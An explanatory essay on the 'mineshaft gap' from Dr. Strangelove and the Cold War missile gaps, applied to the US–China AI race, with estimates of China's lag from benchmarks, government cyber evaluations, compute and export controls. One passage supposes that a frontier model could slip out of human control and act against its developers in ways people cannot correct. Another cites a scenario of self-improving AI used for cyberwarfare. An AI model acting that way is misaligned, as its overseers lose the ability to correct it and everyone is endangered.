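# The "mineshaft gap": the AI race between the United States and China, and the case for limits

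## What is a "mineshaft gap"?

A mineshaft gap is a feared shortfall against a rival that people use to justify having more of something dangerous, without asking whether it is worth having. The phrase comes from the closing scene of *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war. An American general has just learned that all life on the earth's surface is about to die, and he worries that the Soviets might end up with more mines to hide in. Kubrick was making fun of recent history. Twice in the 1950s, American officers, politicians and journalists wrongly announced that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead, first in long-range bombers and then in long-range missiles.

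A similar argument now runs through American debates about artificial intelligence. The United States and China make nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Many people who work on those systems think the technology could do enormous harm, perhaps by slipping out of human control. A common reply in Washington is that America must press on regardless, because otherwise China will get there first. That fear may be justified, since some gaps are real and falling behind in some of them would be a disaster. Calling this a mineshaft gap therefore takes a side, because the label implies that the fear is silly.

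### The War Room

Jack D. Ripper, an insane Air Force general, orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. All but one turn back or go down, and the remaining plane's bomb sets off a Soviet doomsday machine, a store of buried hydrogen bombs wrapped in a fictional substance called cobalt thorium G. The explosion will cover the earth in lethal radioactivity for ninety-three years. The machine goes off automatically if the Soviet Union is attacked or if anyone tries to disarm it.

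In the War Room under the Pentagon, the president's scientific adviser, a former Nazi named Dr. Strangelove, suggests that several hundred thousand Americans could live at the bottom of deep mineshafts for a century or so. A computer would pick them for youth, health, fertility and useful skills, top politicians and generals would be included, and there would be ten women to every man. The men in the room warm to the plan. Then General Buck Turgidson, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asks everyone to look at it "from the military point of view". He warns that the Soviets might hide a big bomb and take over when they come out in a hundred years. Another general adds that they might attack at once to seize American mineshaft space. Turgidson imagines the Soviets breeding faster underground and emerging in superior numbers, and he cries, "Mr. President, we must not allow... a mine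 shaft gap!" Moments later the bombs go off and the film ends.

Turgidson knows nothing about Soviet mineshafts, and nobody in the room has any reason to think that Moscow has prepared one. The Soviet Union, which he fears, has as little future as his own country.

The same reasoning led the Soviets to build the doomsday machine. Earlier in the film the Soviet ambassador explains that his government could no longer afford the arms race, and that the machine cost a small fraction of a year's defence spending. The Soviets decided to build it when they learned that the Americans were working on one, because "we were afraid of a doomsday gap". His source was the *New York Times*. The American president has never heard of such a project. Strangelove had commissioned a study of the idea from the "Bland corporation" and concluded that it was no practical deterrent. The Soviets had therefore built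 a machine that would kill them too, to close a gap that did not exist. Turgidson then says he wishes America had one. Earlier, while urging an all-out strike, he had mentioned in passing that the United States already enjoyed "a five to one missile superiority", a line the Carnegie Endowment's *38th Anniversary of Dr. Strangelove* (2002) reprints among the film's best.

"Bland" is RAND, the California research corporation that the Air Force funded after the Second World War and whose staff coined or refined many of the terms used in nuclear strategy. Its most famous speaker was Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn argued that a nuclear war could happen, that it would not kill everybody, and that governments should plan for surviving it. He briefed Kubrick in person, and Kubrick copied lines from the book word for word, according to *Nuclear Philosopher*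 (2005), Edmund Levin's Washington Examiner review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's biography of Kahn. A table in the book is headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States"; in the film, Turgidson asks the president to choose between two "distinguishable post-war environments", one with twenty million dead and one with a hundred and fifty million. Kahn also wrote a chapter on whether the survivors would envy the dead, and the president asks Strangelove the same question. Kahn liked the film and jokingly asked Kubrick whether he was owed a royalty.

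The satire is a little unfair to Kahn. He did invent the doomsday machine, but he meant it as a reduction to absurdity. American policy under President Eisenhower threatened an all-out nuclear strike in answer to any serious Soviet attack. Kahn argued that the ideal weapon for such a policy would be a machine that destroyed the world automatically. He thought the policy was crazy and wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. According to a profile in The American Conservative, the character of Strangelove owes little to Kahn and more to Henry Kissinger or the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Peter Sellers, who played the part, said the character was always von Braun.

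Researchers did study sheltering Americans underground. In 1957–58 Kahn's colleague Robert Panero oversaw a study of vast bunker complexes under every major American city, according to The National Interest's *In the 1950s, America Almost Built Huge Nuclear Bunkers for Ever City*. In June 1965, seventeen months after the film opened, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn founded on leaving RAND, delivered a survey of the country's mines to the Army's Office of Civil Defense. *An Evaluation of the Shelter Potential in Mines, Caves and Tunnels* (Krupka, 1965) estimated that there was about a billion square feet of good space, mostly in limestone and salt mines, and that it was growing by at least 55 million square feet a year. Krupka believed that a national programme could turn it into 100 million shelter places for under $5 billion. Strangelove had proposed sheltering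 only several hundred thousand people, though for much longer.

Unlike Turgidson, Krupka asked whether mine shelters were worth having. He compared mines with other kinds of shelter on protection and price. He also considered it an advantage that mines are inconspicuous, because a visible building programme in the cities might provoke a strategic response from the other side.

A shelter gap can also be a reasonable concern. The Science Bookstore explains why in a note on a civil-defence document from about five years after the film. Nuclear deterrence treats each side's population as hostages. A government that can shelter most of its people has fewer hostages to lose, so it might begin to consider striking first. On that reasoning, a large Soviet lead in shelters could have been dangerous before a war, but Turgidson is wrong to keep worrying about it afterwards.

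### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In February 1954 the magazine *Aviation Week* described a new Soviet jet bomber, the Myasishchev M-4, that could carry a nuclear bomb to the United States. NATO called it the Bison. At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers thought they had seen twenty-eight aircraft rather than eighteen. Western analysts extrapolated from that count and judged that the Soviets would have 800 by 1960.

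Eisenhower doubted it but had no evidence either way, so he approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to find out. Its photographs at first made the error worse. On 9 July 1956 a U-2 photographed thirty Bisons on an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases, and in November 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed forecast of the American intelligence agencies, gave the Soviets 150 to 250 heavy bombers by 1958 and over 600 by the mid-1960s. In fact, the thirty Bisons in the photographs were the entire fleet.

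By April 1958 Sherman Kent of the CIA was reporting that Bison production seemed to be winding down. The Air Force replied that the aircraft must be coming out of factories and going to bases that nobody had yet photographed. In December 1959 a British pilot flew a U-2 over one of those factories and one of those bases and found no bombers at either, which settled the question inside the government. The United States had by then built more than 2,000 B-47 bombers, and it eventually built almost 750 B-52s.

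The missile gap followed the same course with higher stakes, because a missile could arrive with almost no warning. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that long-range missiles were coming off the production line "like sausages". The Gaither Committee, a panel advising Eisenhower on defence, produced alarming figures that autumn, and the official estimates began to climb. In December 1957 the agencies expected up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1959. Eight months later they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The Air Force gave higher estimates, and the press published even higher ones.

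| Forecast of Soviet strength | Who made it | What later turned up |
|---|---|---|
| 800 heavy jet bombers by 1960 | Western analysts, after the 1955 air show | 93 Bisons in all by the end of production in 1963 |
| 150–250 heavy bombers by 1958, over 600 by the mid-1960s | Intelligence agencies, November 1957 | The same 93 |
| 100 long-range missiles in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 | Intelligence agencies, August 1958 | No more than 25 in September 1961, by the agencies' own revised estimate |
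| More than 800 missiles by 1963 | Air Force, January 1960 | The 1961 estimate foresaw no early growth beyond 25 |
| 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American | The columnist Joseph Alsop, 1959 | As above |

Even the estimate of 25 was too high, and the United States had been ahead all along. Satellite photographs showed 10 operational Soviet missiles, when the United States had 57. A historian later put the Soviet total at four, including prototypes.

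U-2 flights had suggested for years that there was no missile gap, but they didn't settle the argument because they covered only part of the Soviet Union. General Curtis LeMay maintained that the missiles were in the parts the planes had missed. Eisenhower could not publish the pictures without admitting that he was sending aircraft illegally through Soviet airspace. The Corona satellites, which came later, could photograph almost anywhere. In January 1961 Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, went through the Corona photographs with his deputy. The Soviet R-7 missile needed launchers too large to miss, and they could not find any. Three weeks into the job, McNamara told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States.

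Professional analysts greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force partly because they had judged what the Soviets could build, which didn't show what they would choose to build. A 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, gives the Air Force's 1957 forecast as 500 missiles by 1960 and traces it to judgments about the capacity of Soviet factories. The August 1958 estimate likewise referred to "technical and industrial capability". But the R-7 took as much as twenty hours to prepare for launch, which left it exposed to attack on the ground, and the Soviet leadership preferred to wait for a better missile.

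The other reason is that the gap was useful. It helped the Air Force make the case for buying bombers and missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, accused the administration of manipulating the estimates to hide the danger. The *Oxford English Dictionary* credits John F. Kennedy with the first use of "missile gap", in August 1958, and he made it a theme of his presidential campaign. In July 1960 the Joint Chiefs, Strategic Air Command and the director of the CIA briefed Kennedy and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, on the real position, but Kennedy kept talking about the gap. Historians still argue about how much of it he believed. Khrushchev also gained for a time, because the Americans thought he had weapons he did not have. In 1967 Johnson, by then president, told an audience that "we were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor" and that satellite photography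 had shown how far off the guesses had been.

### The argument, and where it can break

With the names taken out, Turgidson's reasoning and Alsop's come to this:

1. The rival has more of the thing than we do, or soon will.
2. To be behind in it is intolerable.
3. Therefore we must have more of it.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands. It needs a further premise, which people who make the argument seldom state: that getting more of the thing would leave us better off than not getting it. One can write the missing step as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the gap is real or will become so. Let *L* be the loss from being behind that closing the gap would actually prevent, and let *C* be the full cost of closing it, which includes the money, the danger of the thing itself and whatever the rival does in response. The argument works if

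*p* × *L* > *C*

and otherwise it fails. There are three ways for that to happen.

There may be no gap, in which case *p* is close to zero. This was the problem with the missile gap and with the ambassador's doomsday gap in the film.

The gap may also exist but not matter, in which case *L* is small. The Bison bomber is an example that histories usually overlook. It had a range of about 8,000 kilometres, and the Soviets had no bases in the Western Hemisphere, so it could not strike the United States and then land at a friendly airfield. Even a large fleet of Bisons would have been less useful than the number of aircraft suggested. *L* is also small when catching up would not help. If your rival builds a doomsday machine, you are in terrible danger, but building a second one would not reduce that danger.

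Finally, closing the gap may do more harm than it prevents. The film's doomsday machine was cheap to build, and the ambassador counts only the money spent on it, not the harm of a machine that ends up killing everyone.

The rival's response belongs in *C* because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma: steps that a state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. A state that arms itself to close an imaginary gap can therefore create a real one for its rival. In 1961 the United States had 57 missiles to the Soviet Union's ten, and the American bomber fleet had peaked at more than 2,500 aircraft. A Soviet general who warned his superiors about either figure would have been right.

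The inequality also shows why not everyone who feared a gap deserves ridicule. Even a low probability can justify action if the loss would be great enough and the remedy cheap. In 1958 nobody in Washington could honestly put *p* at zero, so some insurance made sense. Eisenhower's best purchase was the U-2, because it provided information about *p* rather than more weapons.

Feared gaps are sometimes real. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments. A 1979 review found that the intelligence agencies' record was mixed. They had overestimated the expansion of some Soviet facilities and underestimated how fast Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. Anyone who had concluded from 1961 that the other side is always weaker than it looks would have been wrong about missile accuracy.

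With AI, a real gap might well be economic. ChinaTalk's *AI Race*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, raises the fear that if China were first to build AI that transforms an economy, the difference in GDP between the two countries could widen exponentially. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 10 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 (illustrative figures), the first is nearly twice as large after ten years. That is a serious *L*, but it depends on the country behind staying on its old growth path for the whole decade and being unable to copy what the leader has done.

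### From missiles to AI

Writers apply "mineshaft gap" to AI policy by analogy, and it is not an established term in the field. The closest thing to a precedent is *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), published by RAND, which Kubrick renamed Bland. In it, RAND engineer Christopher Mouton listed shortfalls against China that Americans were beginning to fear, including a "hypersonic missile gap", a "microelectronics gap", an "artificial intelligence gap" and a "cobalt gap". Mouton wrote that none of these is as laughable as the original, but that each reflects the old belief that any deficiency might be fatal. He wanted the United States to work out which advantages bear on national security, compete hard for those, and cooperate where cooperation is safer.

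The AI version of the argument uses several technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building and running one takes compute, or processing power, which comes from very large numbers of advanced chips. The American lead is the number of months by which the best American models precede Chinese models of equal capability. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower catch up cheaply. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Since 2026, American officials have also used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so a speech about winning at superintelligence may be about much less capable systems.

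The sense of a race between the two countries took shape over about eight years. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the Chinese champion of the board game Go. Less than two months later the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to Arthur Herman, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, the plan set benchmarks for 2020 and 2025 and projected that by 2030 China would be the world's centre of AI innovation, leading in theory, technology and application. He adds that Chinese start-ups took 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, more than American ones for the first time. The plan was a Sputnik of sorts, though it was much better evidence of what the Chinese government wanted than of what it would achieve. American forecasts followed, including one by analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center,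 who judged China to be on course to overtake the United States within a decade and immediately called for a national mobilisation.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These rules and their later revisions are what people mean by export controls. They add to the argument the premise that a country can also deal with a gap by holding its rival back. Turgidson likewise wanted to stop the Soviets from "taking over other mineshaft space". People disagree about whether the controls have worked. A writer at The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, estimates that despite them the American lead has shrunk from more than a year to two to three months.

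In July 2025 the Trump administration released an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race". The large technology companies were already promoting the same idea. Alexandr Wang, for example, had greeted the new president with the message "America Must Win the AI War", as reported in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, objects that the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, when the two countries are on different paths. A columnist at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has similar doubts about the word "race". By June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) was describing two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

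The dispute over the finish line matters because premise 2 depends on it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin summarizes the reasoning he finds in Washington. The two countries are in a decisive race to AGI, and the first to arrive wins a permanent advantage, so the only rational course is to accelerate as much as possible while denying China as many chips as possible. If the advantage is permanent, coming second is intolerable almost by definition. A writer in the magazine Palladium describes how a lead might become permanent. Models that train better models could "take off" in capability, and their skill at cyberwarfare might then stop other states from training their own. On those assumptions, the writer says, AI begins to seem worth pursuing "at nearly any cost".

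*ChinaTalk*'s essay also argues for competing, but it describes an indefinite race with no clear finish line, in which relative position matters throughout and either side can reverse a loss. Being behind in such a race is bad, perhaps very bad for a while, but the side that is behind can recover. That makes *L* smaller than it is in the *Palladium* picture, so competing at "nearly any cost" no longer makes sense.

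AI differs from missiles in whom it could harm. A missile mainly threatens the other country. A frontier model might act against its developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct, which researchers call loss of control, and it would then threaten the country that built it along with everyone else. In that respect, it is more like the doomsday machine. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million will get very different values for *C*, so they can disagree about racing even if they agree on every fact about China.

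Premise 1 has an odd status here too, because the United States is ahead. According to the *Foreign Policy* article, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models trail by a few months. The fear is about a future gap, as it was in 1957. The article also argues that Washington may be making a worse mistake than the Air Force did, by watching the wrong measure. It says Beijing judges its success by how widely factories, firms and foreign customers use AI, and much less by whose model is most capable. The *Cipher Brief* article agrees, and adds that China is probably winning by that measure.

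This may be right, but it replaces the old gap with a new one, which has to pass the same tests. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined. That is good evidence for premise 1, but it doesn't show what the United States loses by having fewer robots or whether it would gain by rushing to match China.

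## How far behind the United States is China in AI?

The best Chinese AI models can do roughly what the best American ones could do half a year earlier. Published estimates range from two to nine months, and most of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap.

### From test scores to months

AI companies compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in fields such as programming or mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed American ones on that index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

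We can estimate the lag from models' scores and release dates. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in the tables of Epoch AI (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 reached only 150.0 in August 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. By this measure, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Small errors in the scores can change this estimate considerably. If Kimi's true score is 148.4, the bottom of Epoch's margin of error, then GPT-5 was already better and the lag is more than eight months.

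Many estimates quoted as "the Chinese lag" are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models this way and most leading American ones don't, so the gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between China and the United States, but not the same. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. An earlier edition of the comparison gave three months and seven points. A Mozilla report from September 2026 also gave a figure of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

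The eight-point gap is larger than a four-month lag would suggest. By Epoch AI's count, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so eight points take about seven months. Epoch illustrates an eight-point gap with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The likely explanation is that the frontier advances in jumps. Just after a jump, a follower can be far behind in points but only a little behind in dates. Four months and seven months are therefore both defensible estimates from the same data.

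### What the governments found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. It borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

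*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that April, on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave it 800 points. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, got 1,260. CAISI estimates these scores from a large table of which models solved which tasks, using a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. With a gap of 460 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro has about a 7 per cent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged the Chinese model to be level with GPT-5, and so about eight months behind.

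DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand and included two whose problems are not public, whereas DeepSeek chose which tests to report. On one of the two non-public tests, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

CAISI has a stake in the results. The Trump administration's AI action plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects a political agenda and points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. But CAISI's later results were more favorable to China. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai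 (formerly Zhipu) released in June, matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On hacking tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February.

The British government's AI Security Institute reached much the same result on hacking with different tests. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. One network requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and a model nearly seven months older on the networks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the Chinese models had narrowed the gap, at least on hacking.

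| Who measured | Chinese models | American models at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | The best at each date | Varies | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
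| UK AISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |

UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill that two American models had made in April 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published early evidence on this question on 23 July 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model, reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models could take full control of the target in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

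### Why the estimates disagree

Kimi K3 caused a fuss in July because it looked much stronger elsewhere. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that it went straight to the top of a popular coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. One technology executive told NDTV that there would soon be no gap.

Some of the confusion comes from percentages, which measure a gap in scores and don't convert into time. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put China 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites a Stanford University report, among others, for the view that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. Bloomberg's 3 per cent is the difference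 between the 81.1 that DeepSeek's model scored on a benchmark called LiveBench and the 83.4 that Anthropic's scored. The same scores mean that DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's, 18.9 against 16.6. Whether the gap represents a month's progress or a year's depends on how quickly scores on that test have been rising.

The gap in percentage scores also shrinks when a test is too easy. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament for schools. GLM-5.2 got 98 per cent and Mythos Preview got 95, a difference well within the margin of error. On the private programming test, GLM-5.2 got 42 per cent and Mythos Preview got 80. An index that averages in enough school mathematics can therefore make the gap nearly disappear.

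Companies also choose which tests to publish, and train for them. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Training for tests is not unique to Chinese companies. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.ai's August model, says companies across the industry commonly buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. It considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine but says the model is probably narrower than its American rivals, which would explain why the gap is bigger on tests nobody could prepare for.

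The estimated gap also depends on when it is measured. A lag measured in time grows daily until the next Chinese release, and China's position looks worst just after an American one. The Korea Times notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on that index against 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. By 27 November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware. Part of the apparent increase from 3 points to 18 comes from a change in Artificial Analysis's method, and part comes from new American models.

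These measurements leave out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a Chinese model that matched o3 was about four months further behind when measured from the announcement than from the release. Chinese companies also hold models back. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, their true lead is longer than the public one, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

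### Compute: what the ratios count

The United States now has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk. The two estimates are consistent if China gets most of its compute from abroad. If the United States had 100 units and produced 100, China would have about 6 and produce 2, so roughly two-thirds of its compute would have to come from elsewhere. This calculation is crude because it treats the compute a country has and the compute it produces over time as the same thing, but 80,000 Hours separately projects that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027.

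People also quote ratios of about 5 to 1 and 11 to 1. A low ratio and a high one can both be correct, because they may count different chips or describe different years. For example, the Chinese company Tencent rents advanced chips from the American company Oracle. Those chips are American if counted by owner and Chinese if counted by user. Some of the chips that Chinese companies rent are in Malaysia, so a count by location would assign them to neither country. Counting rented chips as Chinese lowers the ratio, as does projecting forward to a year in which Chinese firms have bought more American chips.

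The choice affects how one explains the lag. On computing power alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind, twice the 6.5 months that it reports. Those numbers imply a rule of thumb. Sixteen to one is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth about three and a quarter months:

lag in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

The rule gives a gap of 11 months if the compute ratio is 11 to 1, and seven and a half months if it is 5 to 1. If the ratio is 16 to 1, something other than chips is closing half the gap, but at 5 to 1 compute accounts for nearly all of it.

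The rule is loose, however. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 120 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The rule would predict a lag of nearly two years, but Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored two points lower. Epoch marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, but the prediction would be far off even if that figure had a large error.

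### Talent, electricity and data

China also has engineers, power stations and a great deal of data. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, examined all three in *ChinaTalk* and thinks none of them matters much to the frontier in the near term, though some people expect them to carry China past the United States.

Prominent researchers have returned to China, including the founder of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian also estimates that Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and points out that a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less free to experiment. These are good reasons to doubt a brain drain, but they don't account for the people who never leave China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned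 their first degree there, and 80,000 Hours observes that more and more of them are staying to work. DeepSeek also achieved its results with about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Talent could well narrow the gap over a decade, but probably not within two years, since the new graduates will be sharing the same scarce chips.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and AI companies can't use the power without chips. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips in larger numbers. This would become a real advantage if China could make enough chips, which Qian does not expect to happen soon.

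Data gives Chinese companies no lead over American ones, despite the size of China's population and the reach of its surveillance. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, and the big Chinese apps block one another's crawlers, so Chinese and American models are trained mostly on the same Western internet. Companies also now put much more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model is trained on particular kinds of work. Qian cites an estimate that post-training accounted for 5 per cent of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and will account for 55 per cent by late 2026. That stage needs specially made exercises, and China's industry for producing them is young. Chinese companies can buy these exercises, however, so data probably won't hold them back much.

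### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then a little-known company, released its R1 model. The company claimed to have trained R1 for $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, the largest such loss in American history. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment.

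People read too much into R1, as they had with Sputnik. On Epoch's index, it scored between two OpenAI models, one from September 2024 and the other from December, so it was very close to the frontier but had not reached it. The price alarmed investors, because if a small Chinese company could get that close for so little, perhaps the American companies didn't need all those chips.

The scare also left a reasonable worry about how many AI companies China has. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. On that view, Kimi K3's fall in the rankings matters little, because another Chinese company will soon follow. But the Chinese companies are short of money. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

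### Do export controls work?

After R1, many people concluded that the export controls had failed. The controls have certainly had gaps. In January 2026 the American government approved sales to China of one of Nvidia's better chips, the H200, though the Chinese government told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. In 2026 Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers put false labels on others. Renting is the biggest channel, because the rules on selling chips did not stop a Chinese company from using the same chips in someone else's data centre. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

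Closing supply routes to China has had a large effect. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have a more fundamental effect, because they limit what China can build for itself. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips. And because American cloud companies can't get enough chips, a chip that China doesn't buy usually goes to a buyer in America, which widens the gap further.

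By November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting computing capacity. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have idle capacity, and a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it lacks chips. If the reports are right, they are the most direct evidence yet that the controls slow Chinese companies down, though the evidence covers only one company over a few weeks.

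The argument against export controls is that they push China to develop AI without American chips. Z.ai's GLM-5 runs on domestic Chinese hardware, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The Bloomberg analyst behind the 3 per cent figure says Chinese researchers have adapted their models to whatever hardware they can get, and thinks this could weaken the controls. Scarcity may also have led them to build models that are cheaper to run. One of UK AISI's long hacking runs cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek got less far and a price war in China is holding prices down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concludes that America should sell China more chips, to keep its developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but that doesn't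 make his argument wrong.

Beijing's behaviour over the H200 weakens the argument that export controls push China towards self-sufficiency. When Washington offered to sell the chip, the Chinese government told its companies to wait, for the sake of its own industry. It would therefore probably pursue self-sufficiency with or without controls, and looser rules would give it American chips in the meantime. China is also not close to self-sufficiency. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's next chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs between 35 and 50 quadrillion. The controls very likely slow China now and may strengthen it in the 2030s, though nobody can estimate well by how much.

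### What distillation does

If chips were the only factor, China would be about a year behind, based on the larger compute ratio. The usual explanation for the shorter lag is distillation, in which a company puts millions of questions to a stronger model and collects its answers and any reasoning it displays. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny it.

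The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. By the rule of thumb above, that cuts an advantage of 16 to 1 to 4 to 1, and a lag of 13 months to six and a half. The agreement doesn't prove much, because Chinese ingenuity, leaked ideas and bought data would also shorten the lag, and nobody has separated their effects.

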